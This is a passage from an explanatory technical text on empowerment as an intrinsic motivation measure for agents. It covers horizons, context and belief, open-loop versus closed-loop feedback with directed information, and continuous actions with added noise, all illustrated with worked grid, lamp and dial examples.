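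The longer horizons show how well each cell connects to the rest of the maze. In five steps, the worst cell reaches 11 cells, including itself, and the best reaches 46. A cell at the end of a long corridor without branches would reach only six. In an empty 10 × 10 room, a cell near the middle would reach 59 cells in five steps and all 100 in ten. Most of the shortfall from the open grid therefore comes from the inner walls at five steps and from the outer boundary at ten.

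The gap in empowerment between the best and worst cells grows from 1.32 bits at one step to 2.12 at two, then shrinks to 2.06 at five and 1.91 at ten. The agent starts to run out of new places to reach from the best cells, while its empowerment in the worst cells is still catching up.

### Empowerment and distance to everywhere else

Someone who has to be ready to go anywhere in the maze should wait in the cell with the lowest average distance to all the others. Klyubin and colleagues plotted this average against ten-step empowerment and found that empowerment tends to fall as the average distance rises. This is useful because calculating average distance requires knowing the whole maze, while calculating n-step empowerment requires knowing only what lies within n steps.

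A short calculation explains both why the two agree and why they agree only roughly. Let Nₙ be the number of cells within n steps of a given cell, including the cell itself. A cell at distance d is missing from the counts N₀ to N_d₋₁, which is d counts in all. Adding up the missing cells over all horizons therefore gives the sum of the distances:

sum of distances = (100 − N₀) + (100 − N₁) + (100 − N₂) + …

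Average distance depends on the number of cells reachable at every horizon, while ten-step empowerment is the logarithm of only one of those counts, N₁₀. If an agent can reach 60 cells in ten steps from either of two starting cells, the two have equal ten-step empowerment, even if the remaining cells are on average much further from one than from the other.

*On Preferred States of Agents* (Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) extends the comparison to larger worlds. The team treated each world as a graph in which each node is a state of the whole world and each link is an action that leads from one state to another. They measured each node's closeness centrality, the inverse of its total distance to all the other nodes.

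The first graph came from the grid with a pushable box. Following every possible series of 30 actions, starting with the agent on top of the box, produced 419,121 states. At horizons of three, five and seven steps, empowerment stayed constant while the box was out of reach, so it carried no information about centrality. Once the box came within reach, empowerment and centrality rose together. With a longer horizon, this rise began further from the box.

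How the graph was built may explain part of this match. It contains only states within 30 actions of a starting position on the box, so states near the box would be fairly central in any case. In his doctoral thesis, *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies* (2017), Anthony rebuilt the graph from two other starting positions and found the same pattern. But both positions were within seven steps of the box, so this only partly answers the objection.

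The second graph had 400,000 nodes and no such centre. A few nodes had very many links and most had only a few, as in the network of links between web pages. Two-step empowerment already followed centrality closely among the best-connected nodes, and three-step empowerment did so across a wider range of nodes.

The link between the local and the global measure can fail if the world changes beyond the horizon, as it does for an agent that is too far from the box. Salge and colleagues suspect that the link requires a world with much the same structure throughout, and that it would not hold in a world whose rules differ from one pocket to another. Repeated structures can also cause it to fail. Anthony imagines dozens of evenly spaced boxes. The most central place is the middle of the whole array, but an agent that can reach only one box in n steps would find an equally high peak beside every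 box. In 2013, Salge and colleagues wrote that nobody had worked out, even partially, which worlds preserve the link.

Ji and colleagues have since proved a result about a different kind of centrality. If an agent makes separate tries from the same state, and each try ends in state s with probability p, it needs 1/p tries on average to reach s. Mutual information averages the logarithm of p(s|z)/p(s), where z is the skill the agent uses, so it measures on a log scale how many times fewer tries the agent needs if it commits to one skill than if it picks skills at random. From the best cell of the maze, an agent that picks equally among its 85 possible destinations needs 85 tries on average to hit a particular one, while an agent that commits to the right route needs one. The logarithm of that ratio, log₂ 85, is the 6.41 bits in the table. The result holds in any world with separate states,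 but it counts tries and not steps, so it does not restore the link with average distance.

Their experiments also show that the location of highest empowerment depends on the horizon. They used grids with a doorway between two rooms and let each run end at a random time, after an average of one step in one version and 19 in the other. At the short horizon, the middle of each room could be among the places with the highest empowerment. At the long horizon, empowerment was highest at the doorway, from which different skills lead quickly into different rooms.

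### When a longer horizon raises empowerment

In the maze, empowerment never falls as n grows. The agent can reach any cell in n + 1 steps that it can reach in n, by going there and then staying put, so each reachable set contains the one before it. This argument requires an action that leaves the whole world unchanged, and doing nothing is not enough if a ball is rolling or a river is carrying the agent along. If a reliable "stay" action exists, the argument also covers worlds where other actions have uncertain results, because adding "stay" to the end of each sequence doesn't change the channel.

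If the agent has no "stay" action, empowerment can rise and fall as the horizon grows. Suppose an agent starts in a hall with four cupboards and must move at every step, from the hall into any cupboard and from a cupboard back to the hall. After one step it can be in any of the four cupboards, which gives 2 bits. After two steps it is always back in the hall, which gives 0 bits, and after three steps the value is 2 bits again.

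It can also fall to zero and stay there. Imagine a boat that drifts one row down a river at every step while its pilot steers left, right or straight on. The river starts one cell wide, widens to a lake and narrows again to a single pool, where the boat remains:

| Steps from the top | Width of the river | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 cells | 1.58 bits |
| 2 | 5 cells | 2.32 bits |
| 3 | 3 cells | 1.58 bits |
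| 4 or more | 1 cell | 0 bits |

The pilot has as much control on the way down as before, but every sequence of four or more actions ends in the same sensor reading. A sensor that recorded the whole trajectory would still distinguish these sequences. Likewise, an agent that is certain to die within n steps has zero n-step empowerment, whatever it can do in the meantime, if death always gives the same reading. A useful horizon therefore has to be shorter than the agent's life.

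Noise can make the decline gradual. Suppose an agent can set a lamp only with its first action, and at every later step the lamp has a 10% chance of switching by itself. Empowerment is 1 bit with a horizon of one step, 0.531 bits with two, 0.320 with three and 0.079 with six.

Calculating empowerment at a single horizon can also miss a trap. Anthony describes two states with equal three-step empowerment, one of which leads only to traps, states in which the agent can do nothing more. If each state leads to eight distinct results, both have 3 bits of empowerment. At longer horizons, the state that leads to traps stays at 3 bits, because the agent can still choose which of the eight to end up in, while the other state's empowerment can keep growing. The difference appears only in how empowerment changes with n, so an agent that calculates only three-step empowerment cannot detect it.

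### When every place has the same value

If the horizon is long enough for the agent to get from any cell of the maze to any other, every cell has a reachable set of 100 cells and an empowerment of log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. This is the most the sensor allows, but because it is the same everywhere, the agent can't use it to choose between cells. In an empty 10-by-10 room, the horizon must be at least 18 steps, the distance between opposite corners. In any connected maze of 100 cells, 99 steps are enough, because a shortest path never visits a cell twice.

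In the graph of 400,000 nodes, almost all nodes had nearly the same empowerment by seven steps, much sooner for the graph's size, because its well-connected nodes provide short cuts between distant parts. Anthony calls this "boredom" and contrasts it with "blindness", which occurs when the horizon is too short to reveal any difference. Both can affect the same graph. The least central nodes could not be told apart by their two-step empowerment, nor the most central ones by their seven-step empowerment.

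These maps are flat because empowerment reaches one of its two upper limits everywhere, either log₂ |S| for the sensor or n log₂ |A| for the actions. In the saturated maze, every cell reaches the sensor limit. If an agent's sensor also records all its past actions, every cell reaches the action limit. Salge and colleagues' phrase "Tragedy of the Greek Gods" covers both cases, because the first agent can do everything and the second knows everything it has done. A shorter horizon would restore the differences between places for the first agent, and a coarser sensor would restore them for the second. Salge and colleagues left open how to find the right limits on the horizon and sensor.

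Anthony and colleagues suggest starting with the smallest n and increasing it until differences appear. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, avoid choosing a single horizon. They add up empowerment over all horizons up to the length H of an episode, giving less weight to the longer ones:

E_λ = E₁ + λE₂ + λ²E₃ + … + λᴴE_H₊₁.

With λ = 0.95, the value at 32 steps gets about a fifth of the weight of the value at one step. Once the map is flat, each further term adds the same amount to every cell, so the differences from shorter horizons remain. Average distance combines all horizons in a similar way, but it sums the number of cells still out of reach at each horizon rather than logarithms. The weighted total is no longer the capacity of any one channel.

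To test this, the team first trained agents to seek empowerment in a grid world and then trained them to reach particular cells. With a 32-step horizon, empowerment was nearly the same in every cell. Agents learned the later task more slowly if the first-stage horizon had been too short or too long. The weighted sum did well and was not sensitive to the choice of λ. The comparison used one learning method in one small world, and it is stronger evidence that a poorly chosen horizon causes problems than that the weighted sum solves them.

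Having to choose n also weakens the claim that empowerment is independent of any task. In the experiments of *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, the researchers chose the horizon informally for each problem, looking for the shortest one that achieved the desired effect. Tuning n until the agent does the right thing puts some knowledge of the task into the measure. Anthony replies that an animal's horizon would be part of its body, set by how far ahead its brain can plan. But he also expects the best horizon to vary from one activity to another, in which case something other than empowerment has to select it.

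### Ten million sequences for a hundred cells

Trying every action sequence is also wasteful at long horizons. In the maze, ten steps allow 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 sequences, but these end in at most 100 cells, so on average at least 97,656 sequences lead to each cell reached.

Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Impoverished Empowerment* (2011), therefore let the agent remember only a few action sequences. Their agent moves on a grid in four directions and has no "stay" action. It has 64 possible three-step sequences, which lead to 16 cells. If it can remember 16 sequences, it keeps one for each cell and loses no empowerment. If it can remember only 12, it drops the sequences that lead to the four cells easiest to reach. On open ground, these are the cells next to the start, each reached by nine different sequences.

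This preference comes from the selection method, not from empowerment itself. Any 12 sequences that end in different cells would give log₂ 12 = 3.58 bits. The method, called the information bottleneck, groups sequences with similar results, and the agent then keeps one from each group. When the agent could keep only four of the 4,096 six-step sequences, it kept ones whose end cells no other sequence reaches. Anthony later noted as a drawback that such a selection favours extremes and neglects central places.

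To look further ahead, the agent repeats the process from the ends of the sequences it has kept. For a horizon of 15 steps, it works in three rounds of five:

1. It tries all 4⁵ = 1,024 five-step sequences and keeps 16.
2. It extends each of the 16 by every five-step sequence, which makes 16,384, and again keeps 16.
3. It does the same once more.

In total, the method examines 33,792 sequences instead of all 4¹⁵ (more than a billion). The sequences it kept led far out in all four main directions and to more than half of the eight corner points the team looked for.

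A little noise improved the agent's choice of action sequences. In a world of four rooms, a noiseless agent that could keep four sequences often kept two that ended close together, because any two different cells count as fully distinct. When each action had a 5% chance of being replaced by a random one, sequences ending in neighbouring cells became easy to confuse, and the agent sent one sequence into each room. It also learned to push against the wall while passing through a doorway. In open space, three of the four random replacements would take it off course, a risk of 3.75% per step. When it pushes against the wall in a doorway, a random move towards the opposite wall also leaves it in place, so only two of the four replacements take it off course and the risk falls to 2.5%.

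The method is limited as a way to score states, though, because an agent that keeps 16 sequences can have at most 4 bits, so all places with at least 16 distinct results get the same score. Anthony and colleagues accept this and use the method to find promising actions rather than to rank states. On a small deterministic grid, a program can look 15 steps ahead with less computation by merging sequences as soon as they reach the same cell. On open ground, it needs only 4,960 single moves to find all 256 end cells, or 8 bits. Keeping a few sequences makes more sense where paths seldom meet again and there are too many world states to list.

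## What the agent knows before and during the action sequence

In the maze, the agent knew its starting cell and committed to all its moves before making the first. Its empowerment may be lower if it is unsure of its starting state, or higher if it can check its sensors between moves.

### Starting without knowing where

Suppose an agent is in one of two rooms, each with a lamp and two buttons. The rooms are equally likely, the buttons have opposite effects in them, and the agent's sensor shows only the lamp:

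| Button | Lamp in room 1 | Lamp in room 2 | Lamp if the agent doesn't know the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | On | Off | On with probability 0.5 |
| Right | Off | On | On with probability 0.5 |

If the agent knows the room, it can turn the lamp on or off at will, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. If it doesn't know the room, both buttons give the same probability of the lamp being on, and its empowerment is 0. Capdepuy's doctoral thesis, *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (2010), describes the same case in abstract form.

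Klyubin and colleagues call what the agent knows about its starting state the context. A context k might be "room 1" or "somewhere near a wall". It has to be settled before the actions begin, so it can't include anything the actions influence. The agent's channel is then an average over the world states r that are compatible with k:

p(s|a,k) = Σᵣ p(r|k) p(s|a,r).

Let E(k) be the capacity of this channel for a given horizon. There are three quantities to compare:

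- Context-free empowerment, E_free, is the capacity when the agent knows only how likely each starting state is in general. Its channel is p(s|a) = Σᵣ p(r) p(s|a,r).
- Contextual empowerment, E(K) = Σₖ p(k) E(k), is the average capacity when the agent always knows its context.
- Average state-dependent empowerment, E(R) = Σᵣ p(r) E(r), is the average capacity when the agent always knows the exact world state.

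They always come in the same order:

E_free ≤ E(K) ≤ E(R).

Ignorance usually removes only some of the agent's empowerment, rather than all of it as in the two rooms. Capdepuy considers an agent that can step left, step right or stay on a line of three cells, and is equally likely to start at either end. If it knows which end it is at, it can stay there or move to the middle, which gives 1 bit. If it doesn't know, each action is equally likely to leave it in either of two of the three cells, and its empowerment is log₂ 3 − 1 = 0.585 bits.

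### Why knowledge cannot lower the average

The proof relies on the convexity of capacity, which means that the capacity of an average of several channels is at most the average of their capacities.

1. Take the weights p(a) that achieve the context-free capacity, and use them whatever the context is. The actions A are then independent of the context K, so I(A;K) = 0.
2. Learning K as well as the reading S cannot reduce what one knows about the actions. Therefore E_free = I(A;S) ≤ I(A;S,K) = I(A;K) + I(A;S|K) = I(A;S|K).
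3. I(A;S|K) is an average over contexts. In each context k, the weights p(a) give at most the capacity E(k), and other weights may do better. Therefore I(A;S|K) ≤ Σₖ p(k) E(k) = E(K).

The same three steps prove E(K) ≤ E(R) when applied inside each context, with the exact world state as the extra knowledge. They give E(k) ≤ Σᵣ p(r|k) E(r), and averaging over the contexts gives the result.

The inequality holds only on average, because learning a particular fact can lower an agent's empowerment. Suppose a switch controls a lamp on 90% of days, and the lamp stays off on the other days. An agent that can't tell which kind of day it is has 0.763 bits of empowerment. If it could tell, it would have 1 bit on days when the switch works and 0 on the others, an average of 0.9 bits. Learning that the switch doesn't work today therefore lowers its empowerment from 0.763 bits to 0.

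Knowing more about the starting state does not always increase empowerment. If the colour of the curtains in the two rooms varies from day to day, for example, including it in the context makes no difference. Salge and colleagues define the best context as the smallest one, measured by entropy, for which E(K) = E(R). This context distinguishes starting states only where the difference affects what the agent's actions do.

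### A robot dog and a book

A real agent can't read the world state directly, so it has to build its context from its own past actions and sensor readings. The full history is the most it could use, but the number of possible histories soon becomes enormous. Klyubin and colleagues therefore proposed a small memory called a context automaton. It moves between a few states depending on the latest action and the reading that followed.

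They tried this on an AIBO, a Sony robot dog, which lay on a desk. Every two seconds the robot tilted its head to a random angle, and an infrared sensor in the head then measured the distance to whatever was in front of it. During the run of 1,000 actions, they occasionally put a book in front of the robot for 100 actions at a time.

The book changes how the tilt of the head affects the distance reading, so knowing whether it is there should raise empowerment. The robot had no signal for "book". An evolutionary search looked for a two-state automaton that would raise contextual empowerment as much as possible, using only the tilts and distances. The team repeated the calculation for every combination of 2 to 15 bins for the tilt and 2 to 15 bins for the distance, which makes 196 combinations:

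| Context | Empowerment over all combinations |
|---|---|
| None | 0.52 to 2.03 bits |
| Whether the book was there | 0.61 to 2.15 bits |
| State of the best evolved automaton | 0.56 to 2.15 bits |

Each range is wide mainly because finer bins let the calculation distinguish more tilts and distances. Counting the book as context has a much smaller effect, raising the ends of the range by only about 0.1 bits. The ranges alone don't show whether the automaton produced gains in the same cases as knowing about the book did, so Klyubin and colleagues plotted one gain against the other. Where knowing about the book made a significant difference, the best automaton usually came close to the same value. They conclude that the robot could form a concept of something in the outside world purely because it mattered for what the robot could do.

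At the finest setting of 15 bins per variable, 1,000 readings are spread over a table of 225 entries, or 450 once a context splits them in two. Estimates of mutual information from so few readings tend to be too high, and splitting the data by an irrelevant label would raise them further. The team allowed for a related problem by subtracting a penalty when the automaton's state happened to predict the next random action. But they evolved and scored the automata on the same 1,000 actions, so some of the gain may come from fitting chance patterns.

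Capdepuy's simulations avoid this problem with 100,000 random steps. His agent moves in four directions on an 8 × 8 grid and senses only which of the four neighbouring sides have a wall. Without a context, it has about 0.25 bits of one-step empowerment. A search that scored six-state automata by their contextual empowerment found one that raised this to 0.42 bits, and most of its states corresponded roughly to different corners of the grid. A search that used a quicker estimate found one with 0.53 bits, which mainly tracked the agent's horizontal position. Another method compressed the agent's last action and latest reading into six states. This gave 0.69 bits, the same as keeping both in full, although the compressed context kept only 1.95 of their 3.86 bits of joint entropy.

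### How much a context can add

Capdepuy divides the gain from a context into a part due to interpretation and a part due to choice. An agent that knows the context can better tell from its sensor reading which action it took, and it can also use different actions in different contexts. He proves that the gain from interpretation, measured at the context-free weights, is at most the number of bits the context carries about the world state.

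Capdepuy did not find an upper limit on the total gain. In his grid simulations it seemed to stay below the number of bits the context had captured, and he suggested testing other worlds to see whether this holds more generally. A small example shows that it doesn't. Suppose an agent has two keypads, each with 15 buttons, one for each of the same 15 lamps. Only one keypad works, and each is equally likely to be that one. Pressing a button on the working keypad lights its lamp, and pressing a button on the other does nothing.

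- If the agent doesn't know which keypad works, every press fails half the time, and its empowerment is 0.5 × log₂ 15 = 1.95 bits.
- If it knows, it can light any of the 15 lamps or press a dead button to light none. That makes 16 results, or 4 bits.

One bit of knowledge therefore adds 2.05 bits of empowerment. If the agent kept pressing all 30 buttons equally often, the knowledge would add exactly 1 bit, through interpretation alone. The other 1.05 bits come from choosing buttons that work.

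In the two rooms, knowing the room increases empowerment only by helping the agent interpret the result. The agent achieves capacity by pressing each button half the time, whether or not it knows the room. It would have the same 1 bit if it learned the room only after pressing, provided that this later reading counted as part of the result. It could then work out which button it had pressed, but it could not have turned the lamp on deliberately. Capdepuy avoids this case by assuming that an agent with a context can use it both to choose and to interpret. The difference between these two uses is harder to avoid once an agent receives new readings in the middle of a sequence.

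A context can also be a belief, meaning a probability for each possible starting state. In the food-seeking simulation by Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, the agent knows its position and energy but can see whether either of the two sources has food only when it is standing there. In one version, food appears or disappears at each source with a 20% chance per step. An agent that sees food and walks away is therefore 80% sure after one step that the source has food, and 54% sure after five. Its empowerment depends on these beliefs as well as on where it is.

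The agent updates its beliefs and recalculates empowerment at every step, but each calculation assumes five actions fixed in advance. The calculation therefore cannot represent a plan such as "go to the source, and turn back if it is empty".

### Looking along the way

Closed-loop empowerment includes such plans by replacing the list of actions with a policy, in which each action may depend on the readings and actions so far. It is the maximum over all such policies. Open-loop empowerment is the original version, in which the whole sequence is fixed in advance.

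Consider the smallest world in which the difference matters. A display shows a random bit B, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The agent then picks an action a, also 0 or 1. The final state F is a XOR B, which means 0 if a and B are equal and 1 if they differ. This is the two-room case again, with B as the room and a as the button, except that the agent learns B after the sequence has begun. It has four policies to choose from:

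| Policy | F if B = 0 | F if B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always pick 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always pick 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pick the same as B | 0 | 0 |
| Pick the opposite of B | 1 | 1 |

An open-loop agent can use only the first two. Both make F equally likely to be 0 or 1, so open-loop empowerment over the final state is 0 bits. A closed-loop agent can also use the last two, one of which always sets F to 0 and the other to 1, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

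The result changes if the agent's whole trajectory counts as the output, so that the reading is B followed by F. If an open-loop agent picks a by tossing a coin, a can now be recovered with certainty from the pair, because a = B XOR F. The agent's empowerment is already 1 bit, and feedback can't raise it because there are only two actions. The agent still has no influence over whether F is 0 or 1, so the bit reflects only that its action can be worked out from the readings afterwards.

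Capdepuy distinguishes context, which is available before the agent uses the channel, from feedback, which arrives while the agent is using it. The same fact can be either, depending on where the calculation starts. If the horizon in the XOR world began just after the display showed B, then B would be a context, and the agent would have 1 bit without any feedback. An agent that recalculates open-loop empowerment at every step therefore responds to what it senses, but when it scores a future state, it assumes that it won't respond to anything it senses after getting there.

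### Directed information

With feedback, ordinary mutual information no longer measures the influence of actions on readings, because actions also respond to readings. James Massey's directed information, from 1990, counts only one direction. If Sᵢ is the reading that follows action Aᵢ, it is

I(A₁…Aₙ → S₁…Sₙ) = Σᵢ I(A₁…Aᵢ ; Sᵢ | S₁…Sᵢ₋₁).

Each term in the directed information is the information that the actions so far give about the new reading, beyond what the earlier readings already gave. Mutual information has the same form, except that every term includes all n actions, even those that come after the reading Sᵢ. It therefore also counts the dependence that arises when actions respond to earlier readings. *Fundamental Inequalities and Identities Involving Mutual and Directed Informations in Closed-Loop Systems* (2013) describes directed information as the amount of information that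 causally flows from one sequence to another, and notes its role in determining the capacity of channels with feedback.

In the XOR world, the agent's choice comes after B and before F, so the directed information from actions to readings is just I(a;F|B). Three ways of choosing a show what it measures:

| How the agent chooses a | Mutual information between a and the pair (B, F) | Directed, from action to readings | Directed, from readings to action |
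|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin and ignores B | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Copies B | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Tosses a coin to pick a target for F, then chooses the a that produces it | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

In every row, the two directed quantities add up to the mutual information. James and Peter Massey proved in 2005 that this holds for any pair of sequences, and Abel and colleagues restate it as a conservation law. Directed information is therefore never larger than mutual information, and the two are equal when no information flows back from readings to actions. The agent that copies B is like the one that opened an umbrella when it saw clouds, because its action matches the readings without changing them.

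The agent that ignores B and the agent that aims at a target produce the same statistics for B, a and F. In both cases, B and a are independent coin tosses. Someone who saw only these bits could not tell which agent controlled F. They would also need to know the target that the agent picked beforehand. Closed-loop empowerment over the final state therefore has to compare policies, not just actions. In the third row, a alone carries no information about F, although the agent determines F completely.

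In his thesis, Capdepuy uses directed information to give formulas for several ways of using a channel. With two actions, the second may or may not depend on the first action, and it may or may not depend on the reading in between. When it can depend on both and only the final reading counts, his formula is

I(A₁;S₂) + I(A₂;S₂|S₁,A₁).

For the XOR world this gives 0 + 1 = 1 bit. The formula treats the intermediate reading S₁ as still known to the agent when it interprets S₂. Abel and colleagues' general definition, which allows any stretch of actions and any stretch of observations, similarly treats earlier observations as known even when only the last one counts. It therefore gives 1 bit in the XOR world for an agent that ignores B, while the original open-loop definition gives 0. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) presents the original definition, Capdepuy's and Abel's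 as successive generalisations, but the XOR world shows that they can give different values even for an agent that never uses feedback.

### How much feedback matters

Salge and colleagues credit Capdepuy with showing, in one example, that feedback increases empowerment. The later chapters of his thesis use single actions or omit feedback. In their 2013 review, Salge and colleagues also considered only open-loop sequences. They guessed that closed-loop sequences would make little difference in most scenarios and would take much more computation.

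In a deterministic world with a known starting state, letting the agent react to its sensor readings during the sequence doesn't change its empowerment. The agent can predict every reading in advance, so each policy amounts to a fixed sequence of actions. The grids, the pushable box and the maze would therefore all have the same empowerment with feedback. Feedback can make a difference only when chance or ignorance of the starting state lets the agent learn something from its sensors along the way.

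*Variational Intrinsic Control* (Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra, 2016) describes a world in which what the agent knows during the action sequence matters a great deal. A narrow corridor leads to an open square whose cells alternate in colour like a chessboard. On cells of one colour, the agent can safely move only left or right, and on the other colour only up or down. Any other action sends it to a trap, from which it has only a small chance of escaping at each step. Even a valid move sometimes leaves the agent where it was.

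An agent that fixes its moves in advance soon loses track of which colour it is on. If valid moves failed 10% of the time, for example, each move after the first would depend on the previous one having worked, so a fixed sequence of ten moves would avoid the trap with a probability of at most 0.9⁹, or about 39%. An agent that looks at its cell before each move can always avoid the trap.

Gregor and colleagues calculated the exact open-loop empowerment for sequences of one to six actions. It was low in the square and fell as the sequences got longer, so an agent guided by it would stay in the corridor. They then trained closed-loop policies, which learned to reach different places throughout the square. Feedback therefore changed which part of the world an agent guided by empowerment would prefer.

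They designed this world to penalize agents that don't look, so it can't show how often feedback matters. But noise and long horizons are common. In a plainer grid from the same paper, a random push moves the agent after 20% of its steps, and each policy runs for 20 steps on average. About four random pushes would therefore shift the endpoint of a fixed action sequence. The team's 30 trained policies could correct for the pushes and ended in distinct, well-defined places. The reactive skills that Ji and colleagues trained in simulated arenas and in Crafter are also closed-loop. Open-loop empowerment seems a reasonable substitute only if the horizon is short or the noise is too weak to throw a fixed plan off course.

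### Counting the whole path

The expected amount of computation was realistic for closed-loop empowerment over the final state. With two actions and two possible readings, there are 8 sequences of three actions, but 128 policies. A policy specifies a first action, a second action for each of the two readings, and a third for each of the four pairs of readings. That makes seven choices between two actions, or 2^7 policies.

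If the whole path counts as the output, and the agent can observe the world state fully, feedback actually makes the calculation easier. Directed information is a sum over steps, so a program can work backwards from the end. Let Vₙ(r) be the closed-loop empowerment over the next n states from state r, with V₀(r) = 0. Then

Vₙ(r) = max [ I(A;R′) + Σ p(r′) Vₙ₋₁(r′) ],

where R′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the probabilities of the next action alone. With five actions and five steps, the program compares five actions in each state at each of five stages, instead of 3,125 sequences from each state. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote note that their open-loop version, which counts only the final observation, can't be broken down like this.

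*A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (2017) extended empowerment to feedback policies, using the directed information from the path of actions to the path of states. Its simulations suggest that this quantity can guide an agent without external reward. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, following later work by Tiomkin, Salge and Polani, use the same closed-loop form for a person assisted by a robot, since a person sees what is happening while acting. They point out that this form is never smaller than the other forms of empowerment, because every fixed sequence is also a policy and the final state is part of the path.

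The closed-loop value over the whole path also never falls as the horizon grows, because each further step adds a term that can't be negative. This value would not have misled the agent that had to move between a hall and four cupboards at every step. That agent's two-step empowerment over the final state is 0 bits, with or without feedback. Over the whole path it is 2 bits, because the path shows which cupboard the agent visited.

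Those 2 bits describe a real choice that can't be seen from the final state if the agent can do something useful in a cupboard, but they overstate its control if all that matters is where it ends up. In a deterministic world, the formula for Vₙ(r) gives the logarithm of the number of different paths. Counting paths brings back much of what the original definition was meant to remove, since walking round the block and standing still count as different options.

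## Continuous actions and states

Counting end points or whole paths works only if the agent has a finite list of actions. A motor can apply any torque within its range, and an arm can come to rest at any angle. The definition of empowerment still applies to such an agent, but Salge and colleagues warn that the value can be infinite.

### Why exact real numbers give infinite capacity

Suppose an agent can turn a dial to any real number from 0 to 7, and its sensor reads the setting exactly. Choosing among eight settings gives the agent 3 bits, and choosing among a million gives it about 20. There is no limit to the number of settings it can use, so the capacity is infinite. Shortening the dial's range would not make the capacity finite, because even a very short interval contains infinitely many numbers.

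Now suppose each reading is off by a random amount, equally likely to be anything between −0.5 and +0.5. Two settings less than 1 apart can then give the same reading. The agent does best with the settings 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 7, whose readings don't overlap, and its capacity is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the dial has a range of L and the errors have a spread of w, the capacity is

C = log₂ (1 + L/w), when L is a multiple of w.

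| Range of the dial | Spread of the errors | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 3.00 bits |
| 7 | 0.5 | 3.91 bits |
| 7 | 0.01 | 9.45 bits |
| 1,000 | 1 | 9.97 bits |

The capacity grows without limit as the errors shrink towards zero. It also grows without limit as the range grows, because the agent can space its settings farther apart. Finite empowerment therefore requires both noise and a limit on the agent's actions, unless something else already bounds the results. For a pointer that turns in a circle, for example, noise is enough.

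A computer stores numbers with finite precision, so a simulation never produces an infinite value. But if every action sequence ends in a slightly different state, empowerment has the same value everywhere, n log₂ |A|, as it did for the agent that sensed a record of its own actions.

The calculation for the dial uses differential entropy, the continuous version of entropy. It replaces the sum with an integral over the probability density p(x):

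h(X) = −∫ p(x) log₂ p(x) dx.

For a variable that is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of width w, this is log₂ w. A width of 8 gives 3 bits, a width of 1 gives 0 and a width of ¼ gives −2. Differential entropy can therefore be negative. It also depends on the units, since changing metres to centimetres adds log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. Neither oddity affects mutual information, which is still a difference:

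I(A;S) = h(S) − h(S|A).

The dial's readings lie in an interval of width L + w, so h(S) is at most log₂ (L + w), while h(S|A) is log₂ w. Subtracting gives the formula above. Without noise, h(S|A) is minus infinity, which makes the mutual information infinite.

### Choosing how much noise to add

Engineers can measure the noise in a physical robot's sensors and motors, but a simulation with exact laws has none, so the programmer has to add it. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* adds Gaussian noise to the results of actions and interprets it as limited precision in acting or sensing. The amount is hard to justify. If there is too little noise, all results count as distinct and empowerment is close to its maximum everywhere, while too much makes the results of different actions hard to tell apart. The right amount also depends on the horizon and the length of a time step,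 and the researchers knew no better way to set all three than trial and error. They used a variance of 0.01 for two of their tasks and 0.001 for the third.

*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* later applied the same method to a simulated cart with a pole, adding noise only when calculating empowerment and not to the cart's simulated motion. It cites the earlier paper for a noise standard deviation of 0.01, but in that paper 0.01 is the variance, so the standard deviation is 0.1. With Gaussian noise, a tenfold smaller standard deviation can raise capacity by as much as log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits for each dimension of the state. Values of continuous empowerment are therefore comparable only if they use the same conventions, which *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* lists as including the noise or coarse-graining, the horizon and the cost of acting.

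### Ranking states when the noise is very small

The exact noise level matters less if one only wants to know which of two states has more empowerment. Daubt and Redder (2026), in *C-STEP*, consider a deterministic world and add the same small amount of Gaussian noise in every state. Let G be the exact result of the agent's action and W the noise, with standard deviation ε, so that the reading is S = G + W. In one dimension, the argument is as follows:

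1. Someone who knows the action is uncertain only about the noise. Therefore h(S|A) = log₂ (ε√(2πe)), or about log₂ (4.13ε), which is the same in every state.
2. The capacity is the largest attainable value of h(G + W), minus this constant.
3. If the noise is narrow compared with the range of results, h(G + W) is close to h(G). States with higher capacity are then the ones with a higher maximum of h(G).
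4. Differential entropy is largest when all results in the reachable set are equally likely. The maximum is therefore the logarithm of the set's length, or of its area or volume in more dimensions.

This is the continuous counterpart of log₂ N for a reachable set with N members. Daubt and Redder's formula omits W from the first entropy, so it is exact only in the limit of zero noise.

A low-noise formula in *Capacity Analysis of Molecular Communications with Ratio Shift Keying Modulation* (2022) provides an independent check. For an agent whose actions lead one-to-one to results along a line of length L, with noise of standard deviation ε, it gives an empowerment of log₂(L/(4.13ε)) bits, as if each distinguishable result took up 4.13 standard deviations. With L = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is 7.92 bits.

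How small the noise has to be depends on the shape of the reachable set. Suppose an agent can reach any point of a strip 10 units long and 0.01 wide from one state, and any point of a 1 × 1 square from another. Each of its two position readings has a uniform error, like the dial:

| Spread of the errors | Strip | Square |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.97 bits | 13.32 bits |
| 1 | 3.47 bits | 2.00 bits |

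The square has ten times the area of the strip and ranks higher when the sensor readings are fine-grained. When the readings are coarse, the agent can barely distinguish positions across the square or across the width of the strip, so the strip ranks higher because it is longer.

The reachable set also needs to have volume. If the state consists of a position and a velocity, and the agent chooses how hard to push only once, the possible results form a curve. A curve has no area, so h(G) is minus infinity in every state and cannot rank them. With a series of pushes, the possible results usually fill an area.

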